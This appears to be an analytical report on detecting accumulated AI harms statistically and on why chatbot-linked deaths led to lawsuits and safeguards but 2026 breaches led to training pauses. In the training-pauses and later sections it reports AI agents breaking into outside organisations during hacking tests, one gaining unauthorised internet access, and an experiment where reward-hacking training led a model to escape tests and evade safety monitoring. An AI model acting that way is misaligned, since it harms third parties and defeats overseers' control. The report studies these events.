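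This demonstration is suggestive, but it was a fairly easy test. The people who identified the turning points already had the official data. They also assumed that companies seldom make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mostly on mileage. A trigger is meant to check that kind of assumption. A panel's judgement is also easier to influence through lobbying than a number fixed in advance. One compromise would be for experts to settle the case definition, exposure measure and baseline before counting starts, and for a stopping rule to determine when to raise the alarm.

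### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose officials expect 10 cases of some harm a month. If cases occur independently, 16 or more will turn up by chance in about 5% of months. Treating 16 or more cases as a sign of trouble therefore carries a 5% risk of a false alarm in any single month, which is the conventional level. But officials would check every month, so even if the underlying rate never changed, they would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in the first year and a 95% chance within five years.

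The chance of a false alarm grows more slowly when each check tests the running total instead of that month's count, because successive totals overlap. But with an ordinary test at a fixed significance level, that chance still approaches certainty if the checks go on forever. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single test planned in advance.

A sequential test lets officials check the data as often as they like. It can be understood as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets each month against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, no strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting continues. Reaching $100 is therefore evidence against the claim, and officials can sound the alarm at that point with a total false-alarm risk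 of at most 1%.

### Finding the group that suffers most

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to reports from individuals. They want to know whether some group of users suffers more harm than others when officials have only a stream of complaints and the make-up of the user population. To find out, they test whether any group is overrepresented in the reports. If a group makes up a share μ⁰ of users and μ of reports, the hypothesis is that μ is greater than βμ⁰, where β is a factor chosen beforehand. With β = 2, a group that makes up 10% of users would have to account for more than 20% of reports.

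Overrepresentation among reports doesn't prove greater harm, because some groups complain more readily. The two are related by

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to report,

where both quantities on the right compare the group with the population average. Suppose the test establishes that a group has at least 1.75 times its share of reports, and officials are willing to assume that no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as the average. The group's risk of harm must then be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If the assumption about reporting is wrong, so is the bound, and complaints alone can't show whether it is wrong.

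The test updates a running score after each report:

ωₜ = ωₜ₋₁ + ln(1 + λₜ(xₜ − βμ⁰)).

Here xₜ is 1 if report t comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λₜ is the size of the bet, a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier reports. The score ω is the logarithm of the gambler's stake. The alarm sounds when ω reaches ln(number of groups / error rate), so testing more groups raises the threshold for each one.

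For a group with 10% of users, β = 2 and a constant bet of λ = 1, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If it sends half of them, the stake typically grows by a factor of 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 every two reports. With 29 groups and an error rate of 0.1, the stake has to reach 29 / 0.1 = 290, which takes about 31 reports at that rate.

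Dai and colleagues searched the American database of reported vaccine side effects for cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by sex and age into 29 groups and ran the betting test on the reports in the order they had arrived. With β = 2 and an error rate of 0.1, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Researchers later confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group. The test also tended to work quickly when the reports came in a different order, flagging some group within 100 reports in about 80 of 100 shuffles.

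The replay had the benefit of hindsight, since myocarditis was already known to be the condition to look for. If officials had monitored 100 conditions in each of the 29 groups, the threshold would have risen from 5.7 to 10.3. They would have needed almost twice as much evidence, which is still a modest increase for monitoring a hundred times as many conditions.

The quality of reports matters more. In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues used records of refused mortgages to look for groups in which too many people with healthy finances had been turned down, and they varied which applicants were most likely to complain. With β = 1.4, the betting test needed an average of 1,542 reports when applicants with the healthiest finances complained most, but only 718 when those with the worst finances, whose refusals were easiest to justify, complained most. In both cases, the groups it flagged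 had in fact been treated worse. A faster, approximate test did less well. With β = 1.6 and applicants with the worst finances complaining most, the groups it flagged first had on average only 1.05 times the normal risk.

A test of this kind compares harm between groups and does not measure total harm. If a chatbot doubled the rate of psychiatric crises in every group of users, each group's share of reports would stay the same and the test would not detect the increase. A group can also become overrepresented because harm fell in the other groups. The method could show, for instance, that a companion app is especially bad for teenagers, and the natural response would be to change the app or exclude teenagers. A halt trigger based on accumulated harm has to test total harm.

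### Testing the total

The same betting logic works for a total. Let n be the number of cases so far, E the number expected so far, and r the ratio between the suspected rate and the baseline rate. The evidence for r is

n ln r − (r − 1)E.

Officials can track the logarithm of how many times more probable the observed cases are if the rate is r times the baseline than if it equals the baseline. Each case that occurs adds ln r, and each case expected at the baseline rate subtracts r − 1. If officials sound the alarm when the total reaches ln 100, or about 4.6, the risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

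Suppose the normal rate is 10 cases a month and the test is meant to detect a doubling, so r = 2. A month with 10 cases lowers the evidence by 3.1 (10 × 0.69 − 10 = −3.1). If the rate has doubled, an average month has 20 cases and raises the evidence by 3.9 (20 × 0.69 − 10 = 3.9). At 3.9 a month, the evidence passes the threshold of 4.6 in the second month.

Now suppose AI has raised the rate by 10%, to 11 cases a month, and officials set r at 1.1 to match. Each month adds only 11 × 0.0953 − 1 = 0.048, so the alarm takes about 95 months to go off.

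| Real rise in the rate | Months to alarm with 10 expected cases a month | Months to alarm with 100 expected cases a month | Extra cases before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 12 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 0.4 | 21 |
| 20% | 25 | 2.5 | 49 |
| 10% | 95 | 9.5 | 95 |
| 1% | 9,241 | 924 | 924 |

These are averages, so any particular alarm may come earlier or later by chance. For small rises, halving the effect makes the wait about four times as long, so smaller effects do more damage before anyone can detect them. Having more cases shortens the wait but doesn't change the last column, because the extra cases also arrive faster.

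If officials knew exactly how many cases to expect, the test might not be too slow for a very common harm. In the earlier example of 1.2 billion chatbot users, about 2,100 would die by suicide each week even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised that rate by 1%, the test would detect the increase after about ten months and 920 additional deaths.

Unless officials know the baseline accurately, the test can't distinguish a harmful product from a bad estimate. Suppose AI has no effect and the true baseline is 11 cases a month, but officials have set it at 10. The evidence will still grow by 0.048 a month, and the alarm will sound after about 95 months, just as it would if AI were causing the extra case each month. The 1% limit on false alarms covers only chance, not mistakes in the baseline, E, and an alarm caused by such a mistake becomes more certain as cases accumulate. Taking the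 baseline from non-users introduces the same confounding that affects chatbot studies.

Officials can guard against underestimating the baseline by leaving a margin. If they believe the baseline is 10 cases a month but could be as high as 11, they can count 11 as expected. They then can't detect a 10% rise, but a true doubling from 10 to 20 cases a month still sets off the alarm in the second month. In the vaccine replay, β = 2 similarly allowed for a group that files mistaken reports at twice the average rate of reporting. For suicide, where nobody knows the baseline to within 1%, a sensible margin would make a 1% effect undetectable by this method. For a new kind of harm with hardly any baseline, such as people handing over their savings because a chatbot claimed to be a god, a margin would barely reduce the ability to detect a rise.

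The expected number of cases, E, also has to rise with use. Suppose use triples in a year, as in the estimate for conversations about self-harm, and officials leave E at 10 a month. The test for a doubling will then go off within the first month at the new level of use, even if each conversation is as safe as before.

Even with a perfect baseline, the test depends on the value of r that officials choose. In a test designed for a doubling, the evidence falls on average whenever the true rise is below about 44%, so the test will probably never detect a 20% rise. Officials could divide the starting stake among several values of r, though this would delay the alarm slightly. A long quiet period also delays detection. After a normal year, the evidence for a doubling stands at about −37, and a real doubling would then need almost 11 months to bring it up to 4.6. Restarting the count with each major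 model release avoids this, but each restart carries its own 1% risk of a false alarm, so ten restarts could bring the total risk close to 10%.

Cases may also cluster, because one faulty update can harm many people or one death can lead to others. The deepfake counts varied 1.85 times as much as the formula assumes, even after Abraham and colleagues allowed for exposure and media attention. (Elsewhere they report ratios of 12 to 14, apparently for a series based on report dates.) A rough correction is to divide the evidence by the ratio. With a ratio of 1.85, the alarm for a 10% rise would take nearly 15 years instead of eight.

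### When publicity produces the reports

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a trend can be reliable even when the underlying counts are not. A database that records 2% of cases every year will still show a doubling when cases double. This works only if the share stays the same, and publicity changes it. If a famous lawsuit raised the share from 2% to 4%, reports would double without any change in harm, and the test would give a false alarm in the second month.

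Diffuse harms are especially exposed to this because so few of them reach a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell somebody. The report then has to be picked up by the database and accepted as within its scope. If half of all cases survived each of these six stages, 1 in 64 would be counted. If publicity raised the share surviving to three-quarters at just two stages, the count would more than double. The jump in British police reports of AI-related fraud may partly reflect this kind of change in reporting.

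Abraham and colleagues tried to measure how public attention affects the number of recorded deepfake incidents. A rise of about 24 points in Google's 0-to-100 search index was associated with 88% more recorded incidents. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and searches may also rise because there are more deepfakes. They give one clear example of how attention can generate more attention. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported the finding of a "study" that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Readers of that article would have been more likely to suspect a deepfake if they later lost money.

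News-based counts of harm can rise because of the response to harm. When Cruise suspended its self-driving cars in October 2023, its reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the news-based series rose because journalists were writing about the suspension. A halt of the whole AI sector would attract far more coverage, so a trigger based on press reports might show harm rising for months after the halt began, which would make it useless for deciding when to end the halt.

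Reports also arrive late. The average delay for self-driving incidents was 170 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, but some incidents took months to appear, so Abraham and colleagues adjusted the counts for recent months upwards, multiplying the latest by up to five. A fivefold adjustment turns 4 recorded cases into 20, so whether the alarm sounds may depend more on the adjustment than on the cases. Officials could wait until the figures are complete, but this would add several months to the times in the table.

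The best way to keep publicity from distorting the count is to use sources that people fill in whether or not a harm is in the news, such as death registers, hospital records and mandatory company reports. But death registers and hospital records rarely mention AI, so the baseline problem arises again. Mandatory reports do mention it, but they cover only what the developer says it has noticed. An easier check is to compare products. If complaints about one chatbot rise while complaints about its rivals stay flat, general publicity about AI is unlikely to explain the rise, though publicity about that chatbot still could.

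### How much evidence is enough for a halt?

The threshold of 100 was arbitrary. If officials accepted a 5% risk of false alarm, the threshold would be 20, and they would detect a 10% rise in the example after 62 months instead of 95. If they accepted only a 0.1% risk, the threshold would be 1,000 and detection would take 143 months. They would detect a doubling within two months at any of these thresholds. Stricter standards of evidence therefore cause long delays only when the harm is small.

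No single threshold could be right for both deaths and small frauds, because the harm done by waiting depends on what is being counted. With a 10% rise there is one additional case a month, so moving from the loosest of these standards to the strictest means 81 more cases before the alarm. If each case is a death, that is a lot of harm to accept for greater certainty. If each is a $1,000 fraud, the loss is $81,000, far too little to justify halting an industry. But a false alarm could stop useful work at every developer for months and would make officials slower to act on the next alarm. Abraham and colleagues leave it to future research to weigh these harms against each other.

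Monitoring many harms raises the threshold too. Officials who watched ten kinds of harm and wanted an overall false-alarm risk of 1% would need a threshold of 1,000 for each.

The chance that an alarm is right also depends on how plausible the harm was beforehand, so evidence of 100 to 1 does not make the alarm 99% likely to be right. Suppose that one new model in 100 doubles the rate of some harm and the rest leave it unchanged. A model with evidence of 100 to 1 against it then has about a 50% chance of being one of the harmful ones, and a model with evidence of 1,000 to 1 has about a 91% chance. A 50% chance is ample reason to investigate a model and perhaps to withdraw it for a while. The higher standard seems more reasonable for halting all frontier development, especially since a doubling would meet it less than a month after meeting the lower one.

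## Why have diffuse harms led to lawsuits and product changes but no halt?

No developer, court or government has yet halted frontier development in response to accumulated harm from chatbots, fraud or hacking. Families and states have sued chatbot makers, and the companies have added safeguards, excluded minors and retired a model. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their training several times in the second half of 2026, mostly after their models gained access to computer systems that were off limits. These pauses count as halts, though each involved only one developer and part of its work.

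On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for teenagers, launched while it faced lawsuits over suicides, and a two-week pause in some training after its models had broken into another company. The best explanation for the different responses is that the break-ins raised doubts about models still in training, while harm from chatbots seemed to call only for a better product. Weak proof and the lack of a regulator help explain why the chatbot cases move slowly, but not why they lead to product changes instead of a pause.

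### Lawsuits by families

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, alleging that conversations with one of its chatbots caused her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claim. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on that ground (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025).

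The ruling did not settle whether a chatbot's output is speech. Legal Newsline quotes Conway as "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", and reports that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to an Associated Press report carried by Middle Tennessee State University, she limited her view to "this stage" of the case and let the company rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

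In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle lawsuits brought by Garcia and by families in several other states. The companies admitted no liability. Because they settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death, and no higher court decided whether its output was speech.

In the best-known case against OpenAI, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, four months after his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and has argued in court that he misused the product. By June 2026 the company faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. That month Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the death of her 24-year-old daughter Alice. She alleges that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT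 about 41 times over 18 months, and that OpenAI never alerted her family or a crisis service.

IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more cases filed in October 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that the chatbot drew him from questions about Stoic philosophy into conversations that presented death as freedom. They also say that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI told nobody.

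Besides damages, the Habibs want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). At present, each family has to show that the chatbot harmed its child. Such an order would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, which would have to show that ChatGPT was safe before children could use it freely again.

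### Lawsuits by states

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main chatbot companies about at least six deaths and called for safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. On October 14, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued the company in their own courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

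These states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering their residents' health. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT. According to a Reuters story in Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they also want a measure much closer to a halt, a court order barring OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

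Texas followed on October 23, asking for a court-approved independent evaluator to review and approve every new OpenAI model before Texans can use it, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. The state also wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT.

No one else appears to have come as close to asking a court for a halt over harm to chatbot users. But this harm may not be the reason for the demand about self-improving models. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the eight states also cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which are much more relevant to whether OpenAI can control such a model than a chatbot's advice to a teenager is. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either demand. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the eight states by citing the company's protections for younger users and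 promising to keep improving its safeguards.

### Changes to the products

Most responses so far have been changes to safeguards, the lowest of the six steps described earlier. OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raines sued. A year later, it launched ChatGPT for Teens for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. This version reduces their exposure to harmful content and limits their time on the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI introduces ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ as AI safety concerns mount* (2026).

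California made some safeguards compulsory with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will be one of the few official counts related to chatbots and self-harm. However, the count could rise simply because a chatbot had become better at recognising distress, so it would be a poor trigger for a halt on its own.

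Character.AI went further in October 2025, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. The Garcia case was still pending, and no jury had found the company liable.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the subject of several lawsuits, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now had the qualities people liked in GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The company mentioned no lawsuit or injury in its announcement, and software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but nothing in OpenAI's account supports treating it as a product withdrawal over accumulated harm.

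Indonesia and Malaysia took the fourth step, a national block, against Grok in January 2026 over the sexualised images described earlier. xAI limited its image tools to paying subscribers, then a few days later barred all users of Grok on the social network X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Both governments restored access within about a month. The blocks concerned use inside the two countries, and xAI does not appear to have paused training any model because of them.

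### The training pauses of 2026

Discrete incidents, by contrast, led to the training pauses. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Days later, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test.

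Much of what the two companies paused was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic's November delay affected pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.

| When | Developer | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its model Astra had critical hacking ability |
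| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | The same |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Four incidents during hacking tests |
| September | OpenAI | RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

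OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the first pause, immediately after the break-in, the company also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that the large run had restarted, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

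Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by August 31 the company had restarted most of its reinforcement learning but was keeping some high-risk environments closed until people could review them or it had improved its monitoring software. The company had also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and these resumed once the testers agreed to new rules.

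OpenAI's September pause followed a smaller incident, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company says it contained the incident. It resumed training on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also stopped the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

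Anthropic's latest delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 30 essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that calls the delay proactive. The delay's main purposes were to guard the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

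None of these pauses resembles the proposed worldwide halts. In the same essay Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which depends on a judgement about future models.

The amount of harm doesn't explain which problems led to a pause. In September, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days because one model had limited access to the internet. At least 18 lawsuits over the company's chatbot, some of them about deaths, had led to no publicly known pause in that training.

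### What courts can order

A court in a private lawsuit deals with the dispute between the parties. If the Raines win, OpenAI will probably have to pay them, and a judge might also order changes to ChatGPT. Stopping work on a future model seems unlikely to compensate them or correct the defect they allege.

Judges have more discretion in state lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta, the owner of Instagram, to pay $942 million in a child-safety case and to prevent minors from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. The order did not stop Meta from training new models.

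A public nuisance claim suits diffuse harm better than a claim about one death does, because public nuisance concerns the health or safety of the public as a whole. The usual remedy is an order to end the nuisance, but a judge who agreed with the eight states could presumably end it by ordering changes to ChatGPT. To get an order against self-improving models, the states would have to show why changing the product would not be enough.

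These limits are a good explanation of why lawsuits haven't produced a halt. They explain little about why companies haven't chosen to halt, because no court ordered any of the pauses in 2026.

### Proof in a single case

Lawsuits are also a poor way to deal with small increases in a common harm. In the earlier example of a 1% rise in suicides, chatbots cause 1,080 of the year's 109,080 suicides. Without further evidence, the chance that a chatbot caused any particular suicide is about 1%. American civil courts normally require plaintiffs to show that causation is more likely than not.

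More generally, if chatbots raise the rate of some harm by a fraction r, their share of all cases is

r / (1 + r).

This is more than half only if r is greater than 1, meaning that chatbots have more than doubled the rate. If the rise is smaller, no plaintiff can win on statistics alone, however many people chatbots harm in total.

Families therefore depend on evidence about the individual, usually a transcript, and the defendant can still dispute what it proves. Alice Carrier had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder. Her mother argues that this made her especially vulnerable to the chatbot's design, but a defendant could argue that the disorder was the cause instead.

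An AI agent's actions are much easier to establish, because the developer has a record of them. Anthropic could identify three break-ins among 141,000 runs, whereas nobody can pick out the 1,080 among 109,080 deaths. This difference might seem to explain why the companies paused training over agents and not over chatbots.

The Grok case counts against that explanation. There was no doubt that Grok had made the images, and many of them were public. Governments acted within days, much faster than any court has acted on chatbot-linked deaths, but only against the product. Anthropic's November delay also counts against it, because that delay happened without any harm to prove. Good proof seems to bring a quicker response without making a halt more likely.

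### The missing regulator

None of the American frontier-model laws described earlier lets an official stop training because harm has accumulated. State attorneys general have turned to consumer law partly because they have nothing better. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for Congress to act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

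But governments with more power over developers have not used it to stop training either. When companies had to pull their companion apps in China, the government could presumably have told them to stop training new models too, but it did not. Indonesia and Malaysia are less informative, because they had no way of stopping an American company's training.

The lack of a regulator also can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic treated the two kinds of harm differently, because they paused training without one. A new regulator might not change much for chatbot users. Amodei proposes a federal law that would let officials ban the release of a dangerous model. According to UA.News, the required tests would focus on biology, hacking, loss of control and national security, so self-harm among users would not be a main concern.

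### Cheaper fixes and contented users

A company that faces complaints about a chatbot can nearly always try something less drastic than a halt, such as parental controls or a limit on long sessions. Even a fix that works poorly can make a halt look excessive. Texas alleges that ChatGPT's parental controls are optional and send alerts only in limited circumstances. It also cites research by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which warned that parents might trust the alerts in ChatGPT for Teens too much. OpenAI disputes how the group ran its tests. If a safeguard proves weak, the obvious next step is to strengthen it. A series of partial fixes could delay any broader measure indefinitely while the total harm grew.

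The companies had fixes for their agents too, mainly better isolation and monitoring. OpenAI could add parental controls while people kept using ChatGPT, but it judged that some training had to stop while it secured the training environments. The pauses lasted roughly as long as this work took. OpenAI restarted its largest run after meeting its new security requirements, and Anthropic reopened its environments as it brought them under better monitoring. Easy fixes therefore help explain both why chatbot harm led to no pause and why the pauses over agents were so short.

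Users are another obstacle to withdrawing a product. When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). By the time OpenAI removed the model again, only a small proportion of users were left to complain, though 0.1% of users would still be half a million people if 500 million used ChatGPT each day.

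Withdrawing chatbots would pose a familiar political problem. Hundreds of millions of people find them useful and would notice at once if they disappeared, while the people who come to serious harm are far fewer and mostly don't know one another. Some of those who object to a withdrawal may themselves be at risk.

A pause in training takes nothing away from users at first, and most of the immediate burden falls on the developer. Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. So the wish to keep users happy explains why companies seldom withdraw a harmful product, but not why they don't respond to chatbot harm by pausing training, which would upset far fewer people.

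### Dread, names and sudden events

Research on public attitudes offers another explanation. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that how risky people consider a technology depends heavily on how much dread it inspires and how unfamiliar it is, not only on how many people it kills. His main example of an accident that people took as a warning was the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear plant accident, which killed nobody but led to much stricter rules and higher costs for the whole industry.

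The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how such accidents change policy in *After Disaster* (1997). He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. The Hugging Face break-in fits this description well, but chatbot-linked deaths do not, because they happen on separate dates and the public often learns of each one only when the family sues. The public learned of Adam Raine's death after four months, Mathias Habib's after six and Alice Carrier's after eleven.

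Lawsuits, however, identify individual victims. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) that people will give generously to save one identified child but show little interest in a small change in the number of deaths among strangers. This may explain both the form and the limits of the response to chatbot harm. When people read about a particular teenager who was harmed, they ask what would have protected him, and the answers are parental controls, age limits and alerts to the family. Nobody can identify the extra victims of a 1% rise in deaths, and measures that would help an adult with no family to alert get less attention.

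Public reaction probably did not cause the training pauses. OpenAI restricted its models' work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and it announced its pause in RL only after the pause had happened. Anthropic delayed its next model in November without any event for the public to react to. Anger over Grok spread to several countries but did not lead to a pause. The companies may still have acted because they expected a reaction. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before it announced its delay, so it had good reason to want to look careful.

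### Models in training and products in use

Loss of control and chatbot harm also have to be addressed at different stages. The models that broke out of their tests were often not yet on sale, so withdrawing a product would not have contained them. If a model may attack outside systems during training, the developer has to restrict the training itself.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence that the problem starts in training environments. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which a model could cheat to get a reward, a behaviour known as reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tried to evade safety monitoring in order to cheat. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave as much. Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating explains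 every incident, but the result gives a developer a good reason to stop and inspect its training environments.

The case for pausing training is less direct with chatbots. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable, and a model acquires much of that manner in training. Families who sued in November 2025 allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to launch before a rival. If that is true, a pause before the release might have prevented some harm. But by the time they sued, OpenAI had newer models, and stopping work on the next one would have done little to correct GPT-4o.

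This distinction may matter more than the one between single events and accumulated harm. Cases that combine the two differently can help show whether it does.

| | Harm linked to a product in use | Problem in a model under training or testing |
|---|---|---|
| One event | Shooting at Florida State University, 2025: lawsuits and a criminal investigation | Hugging Face break-in, 2026: pause in some training |
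| Many small cases | Chatbot-linked self-harm: lawsuits, settlements and safeguards | Reward hacking at Anthropic, spring 2026: a month's freeze on changes to training environments |

The Florida shooting was a discrete event, and the widow of one victim alleges that the suspect had asked ChatGPT for information beforehand. OpenAI denies that its products had any connection with the attack. Florida opened a criminal investigation and later sued, but no halt followed. The shooting was much smaller than the catastrophes people have in mind when they propose halts, so we can't infer from it that a large catastrophe would also fail to lead to one.

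By spring 2026, Anthropic was finding flawed training environments faster than its staff could fix them. No single flaw was an emergency, but in April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for defects and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Anthropic froze the environments but not training, so this was not a halt. Still, it shows that a developer can respond to accumulated small problems when they affect how its next model will behave.

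In both rows, the response came closer to stopping development when the problem lay in training. But there are only four cases, and those in the right-hand column have other things in common. The developer could examine its own records, the remedy disrupted its work more than its customers', and it could decide for itself when to resume. It also had a selfish reason to act, since a model that can break into another company might damage its developer's own systems or help someone steal its weights. We can't tell from these cases which of these factors mattered most.

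A single event in training isn't enough to cause a pause either. KTVU lists break-ins by Google's and Meta's models during tests and doesn't mention a pause in training at either company, though a short news list may well leave one out. Training can also resume despite a large number of incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it had already been training its most advanced models again for three weeks.

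A better test would be a case in which researchers traced a chatbot harm to a training method the developer was about to use on its next model, with evidence as good as an agent's logs. If the developer then paused training, that would suggest the lack of such evidence was the only reason earlier chatbot harms had not led to a pause. If it only added another safeguard, the reason would more likely be who suffers the harm and who would bear the losses from a pause.

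## Have other industries stopped a product on accumulated evidence?

Other industries have stopped products because of harm that came one case at a time, and some acted within weeks. In 2021, American health officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare blood clot. Companies and officials took far longer when the harm was a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and stayed on sale for four years after a large trial pointed to the danger. The speed depended more on how easily doctors could tell the harm from ordinary illness than on how many people were at risk. Most of the harm that people attribute to AI is also hard to tell from problems that would have happened anyway. Even the quick decisions stopped only one product each, and research in the field went on.

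| Product | Cases when someone acted | Exposure | Expected without the product | Time from first warning | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, a vaccine for infants | 15 reports | 1.5 million doses | 14–16 in the week after a dose | 8 months | Health officials, then the maker |
| Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine | 6 | 6.8 million doses | Almost none | Under 7 weeks | Health officials |
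| Vioxx | 1.5 per 100 patient-years in the deciding trial | 80 million users | 0.78 per 100 patient-years | 4 years | The maker |
| Wheels on General Motors trucks | 98 known failures on trucks without campers | About 150,000 such trucks | Almost none, since wheels should outlast the truck | 2 years to an order | Safety agency, but the maker went to court |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | No identifiable individual cases | Nearly everyone | Unknown | About 70 years | Government |

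### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on August 31, 1998. Over the next ten months VAERS, the national system for reporting vaccine side effects, received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. All 15 infants recovered, though eight needed surgery to free the bowel.

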